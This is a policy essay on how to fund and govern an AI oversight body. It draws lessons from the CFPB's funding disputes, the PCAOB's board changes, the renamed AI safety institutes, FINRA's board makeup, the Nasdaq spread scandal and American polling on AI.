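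The Federal Reserve covers its costs with interest on the bonds it owns and sends what is left to the Treasury. It can even run at a loss, as it did from 2022, because it can create the money to pay its bills, which no AI laboratory can do.

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 crisis to police consumer lending, and funded it through the Federal Reserve. The bureau's director requests the amount he thinks is reasonably necessary, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve has to pay it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors, charges fees instead. Its fees for 2026 total $280.3 million for companies that issue securities and $25.7 million for broker-dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*.

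| Source of money | Example | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The Commerce Department's AI testing unit | Either chamber of Congress, by not passing a bill; sometimes the president, by withholding the money |
| The body's own earnings | Federal Reserve | Congress, by passing a law |
| A share of another body's earnings | CFPB | Congress, by passing a law; the bureau's own director, by not asking |
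| Fees on industry | PCAOB | Congress, by passing a law; the SEC, by rejecting the budget |

### The consumer bureau since 2024

Payday lenders sued, arguing that the bureau's funding broke the constitutional rule that federal spending needs an appropriation. In CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7 to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that names a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. He noted that early Congresses had let customs officers and the post office be funded by the fees they collected. The ruling upheld the bureau's funding but did not require a director to request the money.

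In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting head of the bureau. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would request zero dollars for the next quarter, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*. He also told the bureau's employees to stop work. Scott Bessent, who later helped develop the plan for an AI regulator, had issued a narrower stop-work order a few days earlier, during his week as acting director.

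The inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the bureau later reviewed the effects in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). Staff paused 274 examinations of financial companies and 80 investigations. In one two-week pay period they recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees. The bureau also sent a termination notice to the contractor for its complaints database. As a result, nobody passed consumers' complaints on to the companies concerned for more than two weeks, and the employees who would have noticed had been ordered not to work.

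On April 17 Vought sent dismissal notices to more than 1,400 of the bureau's roughly 1,600 employees. Judge Amy Berman Jackson suspended the dismissals the next day. An appeals panel ruled for the administration in August, but the full appeals court took over the case in December and kept the ban on mass layoffs in place.

In July 2025 Congress also lowered the cap on the bureau's funding, from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026) put the new cap at $466.8 million for 2026, less than the $526.4 million the bureau had budgeted for pay alone the year before.

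Vought still wanted the bureau gone, and Banking Dive quotes him predicting success "probably within the next two, three months." That autumn the Justice Department gave him a new argument. By law, the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department read to mean profit. Since the Federal Reserve had made losses since 2022, the department reasoned that the bureau had nothing to request. But the bureau had already received its money during two loss-making years, according to American Banker's *CFPB transfers enforcement to DOJ, to furlough some staff*. Vought asked Congress for an appropriation instead, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2025). If the argument had held, the bureau would have depended on the yearly budget that Congress had kept it out of.

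Judge Jackson rejected the argument on December 30, calling the lapse in funding "manufactured by the defendants" in her order (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*). Ten days later Vought requested $145 million, enough to last through March, according to the Economic Policy Institute. In September 2026, a third judge ruled against the attempt to halt the funding (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

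In March 2026 the administration tried again to cut staff, this time with a stronger argument because Congress had lowered the cap on the bureau's funding. The CFPB (2026) told the appeals court that it could not sustain its spending under the lower cap and expected to need some layoffs by the end of the year. Gradler, the bureau's deputy director, proposed keeping 556 of its 1,174 employees. In June the full appeals court refused to let these layoffs begin immediately and sent the plan back to Judge Jackson. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) notes that the order did not settle how far a president may shrink an agency without Congress.

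Both sides then agreed to pause much of the case until the Senate confirmed a new director, or until January 4, 2027. Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate still had not voted in early December, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was lobbying for him in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

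The courts stopped the mass layoffs, but the bureau still shrank by more than a quarter, from 1,623 employees in April 2025 to 1,174 the following March. In May 2026 it said it would move all its staff to Washington, which was likely to drive more of them out, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). It planned 64 examinations for 2026, after completing 200 in 2024. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) describes the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return. Yet it spent about $550 million in the 13 months to January 2026, so a lack of money can't explain the inactivity. Judges who block layoffs can still hardly order a director to investigate a particular lender.

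The bureau's founding law best protected the duties it spelled out. It requires a telephone line and a database for consumer complaints, and Gradler's plan would keep 90 of the 127 people in the division that runs them. The law also tells the bureau to supervise large banks and other lenders, but it sets no minimum number of examinations. The plan would keep only 77 of the 350 people in the supervision division. An AI charter that told the body to "evaluate frontier models" would leave the same gap. The charter should require the body to test every model above the threshold within a fixed number of days and publish a result.

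### The audit board's new members

The PCAOB is a closer model for the proposed AI body, since it is funded by industry fees and supervised by the SEC. In spring 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. They chose that bill because it was going through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

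Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a clause in a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose, and keeping the clause then takes 60 votes. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its procedures, found that abolishing the board broke this rule, and Republicans dropped the clause.

The Byrd rule gave the consumer bureau less protection. The parliamentarian also rejected an attempt to cut the bureau's cap to zero, but the reduction to 6.5 per cent became law. A simple majority in the Senate can therefore take away much of a body's income, even when abolishing the body would take 60 votes.

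The SEC could replace the PCAOB's members without Congress. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The following January, the SEC named four new members to the five-seat board, led by Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young. Members serve staggered terms, which should have prevented the SEC from replacing so many at once, but the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will since the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on the board. It also replaced all five members in 2017 and four in 2021, so both parties have done this.

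The SEC also has power over the board's money because it approves the budget. In December 2025 the board cut its spending plan by 9 per cent to $362.1 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The chair's salary fell by 52 per cent and other members' by 42 per cent. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* describes the SEC pressure that preceded these pay cuts. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* lists reductions of $6 million for inspections and $4 million for enforcement.

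These cuts were modest, since the new budget was only 4 per cent below what the board spent in 2025 and the SEC had lost 15 per cent of its own staff. The new leadership may matter more, because Thomson Reuters expects it to regulate more moderately and reflect more of the auditors' views. The salary cuts are a warning for an AI body, because a supervisor that objected to paying an audit official half a million dollars would find it easier to attack a laboratory full of engineers on $1 million each. Without that pay, the body would lose much of its reason for being private.

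### AI institutes without a founding law

The consumer bureau and the audit board had founding laws that their opponents had to change or work around, but the government AI institutes of 2023 had no such laws.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute days later. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and replaced it with a deregulatory one. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) describes a shift towards standards and innovation, with evaluations concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Because the institute had no founding statute, Lutnick could make the change by announcement,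 without a vote in Congress, and opponents had no such law to cite in court.

Congress had a chance to prevent this in 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills to write the institute into law. The bills had support from AI companies but died when that Congress ended.

Britain's AI Safety Institute underwent a milder change. The government founded it in November 2023, also without a statute, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still lists it, under its old name, among the AI governance arrangements in operation.

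Both institutes kept much of their most important work, and a narrower mandate may suit a small team. But a minister who can remove bias from an institute's remit by announcement can also remove biological weapons. The lack of a statute also explains why the institutes were set up so quickly. Both governments had announced theirs by early November 2023, while Congress still had not passed a law for the American one three years later.

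### Empty seats and acting heads

Many boards need a quorum, a minimum number of members for a valid vote, so opponents can stop such a board by leaving its seats empty. The Export-Import Bank needs three of its five directors to approve a loan above $10 million. Its lending authority lapsed in the summer of 2015, and Congress restored it that December. Senators who had lost the vote on renewal then kept the bank from making large loans until May 2019 by not holding votes to confirm enough directors.

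A body that loses its quorum can't simply carry on. At the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and workers, the two remaining members decided cases from 2008 until 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled that the board had needed at least three. The ruling put nearly 600 decisions in doubt. Trump left the same board without a quorum for most of 2025 by firing one member.

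An AI board with eleven seats and a fixed quorum of six would be unable to act once six seats were empty. Its charter could define the quorum as a majority of the members in office, with a minimum of perhaps four so that two or three people could not decide for the whole board. Members could also stay in office until their successors arrived. If hospitals, insurers and other users elected some of the directors, neither the president nor a Senate committee could keep those seats vacant. The PCAOB had a less deliberate vacancy in February 2026, when one new member could not join because he was still running another regulator, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis and Board Members Calabria and Laughton Sworn In* (2026).

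An opponent can control an agency through an acting head as well as by leaving seats empty. Federal law limits how long an acting official may serve, but nominating a permanent replacement extends the limit. In November 2025 the administration nominated Stuart Levenbach, a budget official little known in consumer finance, to run the CFPB. A spokesperson reportedly admitted that the nomination was a manoeuvre to keep Vought in charge, and it gave Vought another 210 days, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau* (2026). The bureau's founding law makes the deputy director its acting head when the director is absent, but in 2017 a judge let Trump's choice serve over the deputy's objection. A private AI body could avoid this problem by having its board choose the chief executive.

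### A levy on computing

Thomas would fund his AI regulator with a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set the levy's minimum and maximum as percentages of computing spending. The regulator would propose its own budget, subject to its supervisor's approval. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American hardware, and no single developer could do much harm by threatening to stop paying.

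At his benchmark of $1 million a year for an engineer, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year. If computing spending were $500 billion a year, a round number for illustration, a levy of 0.04 per cent would cover them. The body would also need lawyers, secure buildings and a lot of computing of its own. If those doubled the cost to $400 million, a little more than the PCAOB's budget, the levy would still be only 0.08 per cent.

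The minimum levy is the best part of the plan. If the law set the levy between 0.06 and 0.1 per cent, it would raise $300 million to $500 million, and a hostile supervisor could cut the body's $400 million budget by at most a quarter. The CFPB's funding had a cap but no minimum, so Vought could request zero funding.

A minimum set as a percentage of computing spending, though, would rise and fall with the industry. If a slump halved that spending to $250 billion, the minimum would drop from $300 million to $150 million, even though the models already in use would be no safer. Congress could instead set the minimum in dollars, adjust it for inflation and let the body keep a year's budget in reserve. It would also have to define computing spending carefully, because a levy on cloud bills alone would miss developers that train on their own machines, as Google does, and would encourage others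 to do the same.

Thomas's levy needs a statute, since a president can't impose one by executive order. Even with a statute, several people could still block the money:

- **Congress** could probably lower the rate by a simple majority through reconciliation, as it did with the CFPB's cap.
- **The supervisor** could leave the budget unapproved. The charter should let the previous year's budget continue until the supervisor approves a new one.
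- **The body's own head** could decline to collect the levy, so payment should fall due automatically.
- **The computing companies** could refuse to pay. If only the Justice Department could sue them for the money, a hostile president could tell it not to.

### Whether self-funding escapes democratic control

Congress controls the executive branch largely by controlling its money, so a regulator with its own income has less reason to listen to elected officials. Justice Samuel Alito made this objection in his 2024 dissent, complaining that the CFPB could "bankroll its own agenda". Vought (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*, told senators that he had found an agency that "had gone far beyond its statutory mandate." Annual appropriations let a single chamber withhold money from a regulator that exceeds its mandate, whereas critics of a levy-funded regulator would have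 to pass a new law.

The CFPB's history answers part of this objection. Congress kept control of the bureau's funding and in 2025 cut the cap nearly in half, which was a democratic check whether or not the cut was wise. With the zero-dollar request and the theory about earnings, however, Vought was trying to do by himself what Congress had declined to do. He answered to an elected president, which gave him a fair claim to change the bureau's priorities, but not to close it. A rule that makes funding automatic protects Congress's decision from the officials who are supposed to carry it out.

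The objection is stronger against an AI body that can block models than against one that only tests them and publishes the results. A company that loses billions of dollars because the body made a mistake should be able to complain to somebody with power over its budget. Congress could review the range of the levy every five years, after public hearings, and the old range would stay in force if Congress passed nothing new. The body would then have to defend its spending regularly, but its opponents would need to win a vote to reduce it.

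## Capture by the companies it oversees

A levy on computing would make it hard for Congress to cut off an AI oversight body's funding, but the money would still come from the industry. The industry would also supply many of the body's engineers, some of its directors and nearly all its information about unreleased models. Companies that could influence the body's decision-makers would have no reason to attack its charter or budget.

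### How an industry gains control of its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, while many people at the time assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public, even if they sometimes did it badly. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938.

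His explanation depends on how gains and losses are spread. Suppose a weak safety rule saves four AI companies $500 million each a year and costs 300 million Americans about $7 each in fraud and cyber-attacks. The public loses $2.1 billion and the companies gain $2 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company can pay lawyers to defend it, and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon reading a draft rule to save $7. A single company could have even more at stake. The Cato Institute points out that a regulator like FINRA, with power over AI releases, could decide whether a developer may sell a model at all.

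Regulators also depend on companies for information. Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that officials in technical fields find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. According to INSEAD Knowledge, this knowledge gap is wider in AI than in finance.

Staff may also move between the overseeing body and the companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year may hesitate to embarrass it, though he might also want to show how hard he is to fool. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found more support for the second possibility, as SEC lawyers who later joined defence firms had generally been tougher in their cases. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a tough securities lawyer can choose among many such firms, while an AI evaluator's most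 likely employers are the few companies whose models he has been testing.

Companies can also get a say in who runs the regulator, which saves them the trouble of persuading its directors later.

All this makes capture easy to allege. Nearly every lenient rule helps somebody in the industry, and some lenient rules are correct. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore set a stricter test. A critic must say what the public interest required and defend that view against alternatives. The critic must then show that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off having the regulator, from strong capture, where it would be better off without one. Most people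 who complain of capture don't make this distinction, though it decides whether the remedy is reform or abolition.

### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

Nasdaq in the early 1990s comes about as close as any case to passing that test. Its dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. Many dealers competed to trade the popular stocks, so spreads of one eighth should have been common.

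William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). Traders in similar stocks on the older exchanges used all the eighths. If nobody quotes odd eighths, the narrowest spread is a quarter of a dollar. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other ordinary causes, and they asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

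An investor who bought 200 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost $50 if the spread was a quarter of a dollar, compared with $25 if it was an eighth. Few investors would notice the difference or sue over it, but the dealers collected on millions of shares a day. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Almost immediately, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and the spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half.

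The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, owned Nasdaq and policed it. In August 1996 the SEC reported that the association had failed to investigate Nasdaq's dealers adequately and that the dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. The SEC also found that the association had pursued some small traders, whom the dealers disliked, more keenly than it pursued the dealers. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance over five years. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), it also accepted 14 undertakings, including substantial independent representation on its board and an audit committee with a majority from outside the industry. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a separate lawsuit by investors.

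The sudden fall in spreads was good evidence of what honest competition would have produced. Investigators also had direct evidence of intent, in recordings of traders complaining to rivals who had narrowed a spread. Few accusations of capture come with evidence like this. The association had far better access than outsiders but had not looked hard enough, so it was left to two professors to find the pattern. They could do so because Nasdaq kept a record of the dealers' quotes, whereas no outsider has a comparable record of how an unreleased AI model behaves.

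The reforms may not last much longer than thirty years. On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats on a board of 13 to 20. Public governors would then hold between 41.7 and 47.4 per cent of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now control enforcement decisions. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokerages still have an interest in lighter rules. Bureaucracy Times reports that the change would also allow an industry majority on the committee that nominates governors. This deserves more attention than the number of seats, because the companies would also gain influence over who fills the public ones. The SEC was still considering the request in late November, so an AI charter that copied FINRA's structure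 might end up with a board run by industry.

### Bankers on the Reserve Bank boards

The Federal Reserve had a milder version of the same problem after 2008. Member banks elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, and the Board in Washington appoints the other three. Some directors' companies borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the crisis. JPMorgan Chase's head, Jamie Dimon, sat on the New York Reserve Bank's board when it put up about $29 billion to help his bank buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

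The chairman of that board, Stephen Friedman, held one of the public seats. He was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. When Goldman came under the Federal Reserve's supervision in September 2008, he needed a waiver to keep his seat, and he bought more Goldman shares before he received the waiver. He also led the search for the Reserve Bank's next president. The job went to William Dudley, a former Goldman economist who had worked at the Reserve Bank for two years. Friedman said he had broken no rules, and resigned in May 2009.

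The Government Accountability Office examined the Reserve Banks' boards, as the Dodd-Frank Act required, and reported in October 2011. In 2010, 78 of the 108 directors were white men. Directors of every class could have ties to finance, including those meant to represent the public. The auditors warned that such ties could create the appearance of a conflict of interest, though they did not conclude that any director had used a board seat to get a loan. They recommended that Reserve Banks publish more about how they were run and write down a procedure for waivers.

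Friedman's case does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the emergency programmes were open to many companies and regional directors did not design them. It is better evidence that a "public" seat offers no protection unless the charter specifies which kinds of income, shares and past jobs disqualify a candidate.

Congress had already reduced the banks' role in choosing a Reserve Bank's president through Dodd-Frank. All nine of the Reserve Bank's directors used to make the choice, subject to approval in Washington. The three directors who represent the banks no longer vote. This was an improvement, but banks still elect three of the six directors who do.

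### Counting votes on an AI board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Thomas uses this board as his starting point and wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three seats.

Without the chief executive, 22 governors vote, ten from industry and 12 independents. A majority is 12, so the industry governors need two independents to win, even if they all vote together. If the chief executive also votes, a majority of the 23 is still 12, and the industry governors could win with the chief executive and one independent. If the chief executive doesn't vote and three independents miss a meeting, the industry governors win 10 to 9.

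The ten will not always agree. Thomas points out that companies want regulators to scrutinize their rivals, and that a given standard costs some developers more than others. These differences would probably divide the ten over a rule that hits one company's method of training. They would divide them much less over a rule that costs every company money, such as a compulsory 30-day wait before release, and an independent majority matters for rules of that kind.

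How new independents get their seats could matter more than the numbers. Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. He argues, reasonably, that companies should respect the people who judge them, and he thinks approval by both sides is the most reliable way to get such people. Requiring both approvals also stops the companies from installing anyone the independents distrust.

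But six of ten industry governors would have to approve each candidate, so any five could block one. That could deter a scientist who had called for stopping a release from seeking a seat. Once every seat had turned over, every independent, except perhaps someone from the original group, would have been approved by at least six industry governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe a related worry about FINRA as "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities.

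The five could also gain control by rejecting every candidate. Suppose two independents' terms end each year and their seats stay empty until both groups agree on successors. After a year, the board would be split 10 to 10 between independents and industry. The next independent to leave would give industry a 10 to 9 majority.

Under Thomas's safeguards, the founding law would name the first independents or set up a mixed committee to choose them. Only the board could remove a governor, and independents could have no material business relationship with a member company. The supervisor could veto a candidate, enforce rules directly against companies and punish the body for neglecting its duties. These safeguards would limit the damage from a weak board, but none would fill a vacant seat. Letting governors stay until their successors take office would prevent the 10–9 majority, but it would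 also let five industry governors keep a compliant independent in place for years by rejecting every replacement. A better rule would let the sitting independents fill a seat on their own after the industry governors had rejected two candidates.

Demis Hassabis has given less detail about his board. Fortune (2026) reports that it would include independent experts and people from the open-source AI community. Open-source developers compete with companies that sell closed models, so they might object to rules that protect the big labs. Hassabis's body would also decide which models count as frontier, and therefore which developers its rules cover. Thomas's plan to leave that decision to the supervisor is safer.

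### Few firms, shared investors and limited access

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerages, and small brokerages often want different rules from Wall Street banks. It can divide its industry seats among different kinds of firm, and in 2024 it reserved three for large firms, one for mid-size firms, three for small ones and three for specialists of various kinds.

An AI body might begin with five member companies. Thomas would have them elect the industry governors, to stop any single firm from pushing rules that suit only itself. If each company cast one vote for each of ten seats, three companies that agreed on a list could fill all ten, and the other two would have no governor they had chosen. Giving each of the five firms its own seat would make the board smaller, although Thomas objects that this arrangement would make it too large. A board of 12 independents and five company governors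 would need nine votes for a majority, so the companies would have to win over four independents, rather than the two they would need with ten governors.

Even five companies would have overlapping interests. Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Thomas cites voting blocs based on such cross-ownership as one reason for an independent majority. The charter could go further and treat companies with a large common owner as one voter. Its test for independence should also cover money from AI developers' investors and cloud providers, because a professor whose research Nvidia funds might have no formal relationship with any AI developer.

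Experts are scarce, and most of them work for the companies. Thomas would borrow engineers from member companies to help draft the rules. This would keep the body's knowledge current, but it would also mean that people who expect to return to those companies help write the rules for them. The engineers could reasonably explain what a test can measure, while the body's own staff should set the pass mark.

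Mehta recommends a waiting period before officials can join a lab, along with public records of private meetings. A long wait would hurt recruitment, since AI testers barred from the labs have few other ways to earn a similar salary, but the body could pay people to wait. If 20 of its 200 engineers left each year and it paid each of them $1 million for a year away from the labs, the cost would be $20 million, or 5 per cent of a $400 million budget, which seems reasonable. Engineers would still have to sell any shares they owned from earlier jobs at the labs.

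Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also divide the funding by purpose. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, while money for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean would come only from neutral sources outside the industry. This is a good idea, but it would require a second source of funding, which a hostile Congress could cut.

Some critics of industry funding worry too little about the companies' control over access. A lab that disliked a test could weaken it without lobbying anyone, by giving the testers a restricted version of the model. Mehta proposes counting hours of adversarial testing, with each hour weighted by the tester's independence and access. An hour with the model's full internals counts as 1, an hour with permission to retrain it as 0.7, and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2. Under these illustrative weights, a fully independent team that spent 1,000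 hours on the public interface would score 200, and it would need 5,000 hours to match 1,000 hours with full access.

A captured board could vote for strict tests and still learn little if the companies chose what the testers saw. The law should guarantee testers access, and the body should publish how much access they had next to every result. Otherwise a model that passed an easy test with little access would look as safe as one that passed a hard test with good access.

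### Whether a government regulator would be safer

Ball argues in his 2025 paper that using an ordinary agency instead of an industry board would not solve the problem of capture. An agency also depends on companies for information, and he thinks many groups besides AI companies would try to steer it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI. A single regulator with power over every model would give them one place to lobby for protection, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work. Ball considers such conflicts political and wants legislatures to settle them openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

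He would have the government license several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a company from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. He acknowledges the danger that companies will shop for the easiest certifier and says the plan needs safeguards against it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier shares some of his doubts about government. In Frazier's view, existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging the labs' remedies (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

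Two writers at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, took the other side in September 2026, as the companies were calling for a slowdown. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) warns that companies can use safety as a "moat", because frightening risks make it easier to justify barriers that keep out competitors. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way, and she wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society. Steele would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role and warns against regulation that entrenches a few incumbents and their investors.

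Ball's claim that technology companies rarely lobby for rules to keep out competitors was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight. Their concern for safety may be sincere, and a startup that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. But as Ball points out, a fixed threshold will catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. By then the rules will suit the companies that wrote them.

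Thomas answers the capture charge more directly in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*. He argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulatory body would replace this with a formal, public process. He is right that companies would have influence either way, but those with seats on the body's board could keep their lobbyists too, so the public process may not replace the lobbying.

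Ball is persuasive that an agency would have its own captors, and his list of them is a useful reminder that AI companies are not the only groups that could capture a regulator. He is less persuasive that private bodies would resist the AI companies. Wilkins and Steele are more convincing about the danger of the companies capturing private bodies, but a public regulator would still need the companies' engineers and models. Whichever form Congress chose, guaranteed access and well-paid independent staff would probably do more to prevent industry capture than making the regulator public.

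### Evidence for a populist attack

Populist critics don't have to meet Carpenter and Moss's test. In 2012 Senator Bernie Sanders published a list of at least 18 current and former Reserve Bank directors whose banks and companies had received more than $4 trillion in crisis loans. The total counted loans again each time they were renewed, as the $16 trillion figure had the year before. But the directors' names and employers were accurate, and explaining overnight lending would not have made the list look good. Biddle's loans to congressmen had similarly helped Jackson's case against the Bank, whether or not they bought any votes.

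An AI body would be easy to attack like this. A critic could count how many of its 22 governors had worked for a developer, owned shares in one or taken research money from an investor. A result such as 15 of 22 would fit in a headline. The attack could come from either party. On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier article in the same publication that called bodies like FINRA an "administrative state inside the administrative state". People on the left could use the same list to argue that billionaires were regulating themselves.

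The body would also find it hard to disprove a charge of capture. After the Nasdaq scandal, anyone could see that spreads had narrowed, but nobody can yet measure how safe a frontier model should be, so a critic could call any approval a favour. The body could at least publish each staff recommendation next to the board's decision. Critics would have a real case if the board had overruled its staff 20 times in five years and 19 of those decisions had helped a developer, but a much weaker one if it had overruled them only twice, once for a developer and once against.

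Both institutions survived their scandals. The SEC could order the dealers' association to change its board, and Congress could take a vote away from bankers, so angry politicians had an alternative to abolition. A charter that let the supervisor order changes to an AI body's board would give reformers the same kind of alternative.

### When guarding against companies helps the president

That power to order changes could also help a president control the body. Many protections against industry capture have this problem because they give a public official power over the board, its rules or its information.

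| Protection against the companies | How a president could misuse it |
|---|---|
| The supervisor can veto new independent governors | Veto every candidate until the board nominates a loyal one |
| The supervisor can rewrite a weak rule | Weaken a strict rule, or write one that hurts a disfavoured company |
| Companies must give officials detailed reports on their models | Use the reports for surveillance or to pressure a company |
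| The body may not hire from the companies | Staff it largely with people on loan from government agencies |

The supervisor's veto could even give the industry control of the board. If the supervisor rejected every nominee and three independent seats fell vacant, the ten company governors would outnumber the remaining nine. A president friendly to the labs could let this happen without appointing anyone. Letting the independents fill seats after two industry rejections would not prevent it. The charter should therefore also limit how many candidates the supervisor can veto for each seat and require written reasons.

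Mehta takes the danger from the state more seriously than most AI proposals do. He warns that a government coordinator could demand secret access to models, force companies to help intelligence services, or retaliate against labs that had fallen out of favour. His remedies include legal limits on how officials may use reported data, review by judges, and an oversight board with seats for both labs and civil society. He would therefore protect the labs from the government partly by giving them the seats that critics of industry capture want to remove.

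Choosing the independents in several ways would be safer. A board could have 12 independents and seven company governors. Hospitals, insurers and other users would elect four of the independents, scientific academies would name four, and Thomas's double approval would fill the last four. If the companies blocked all four double-approval seats, the other eight independents could still outvote the seven company governors. The president could pressure the academies, many of which depend on federal grants, but he would have no formal power over the users' four seats. Some of those users would be large customers of the same AI companies, so the charter would have to require disclosure of their contracts too.

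## Who would attack an AI oversight body, and who would defend it

Many Americans would listen to critics who publicized board members' ties to AI companies. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters in ten states turned against the data centres that run it. But most Americans also want the government to regulate AI more, so many of the people angriest at the companies would attack an oversight body for being too weak, and some would want to replace it with a tougher one.

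### Public opinion in late 2026

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between September 24 and 28 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

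Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio was about two to one.

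Wording matters much more on the question of extinction. Quinnipiac University asked in a September poll, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe the risk is real, but people can be somewhat concerned about what "could potentially" happen and still think it very unlikely. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results of a stricter question, which Ipsos put to 2,545 adults in October. A third of them saw a high risk of human extinction from AI.

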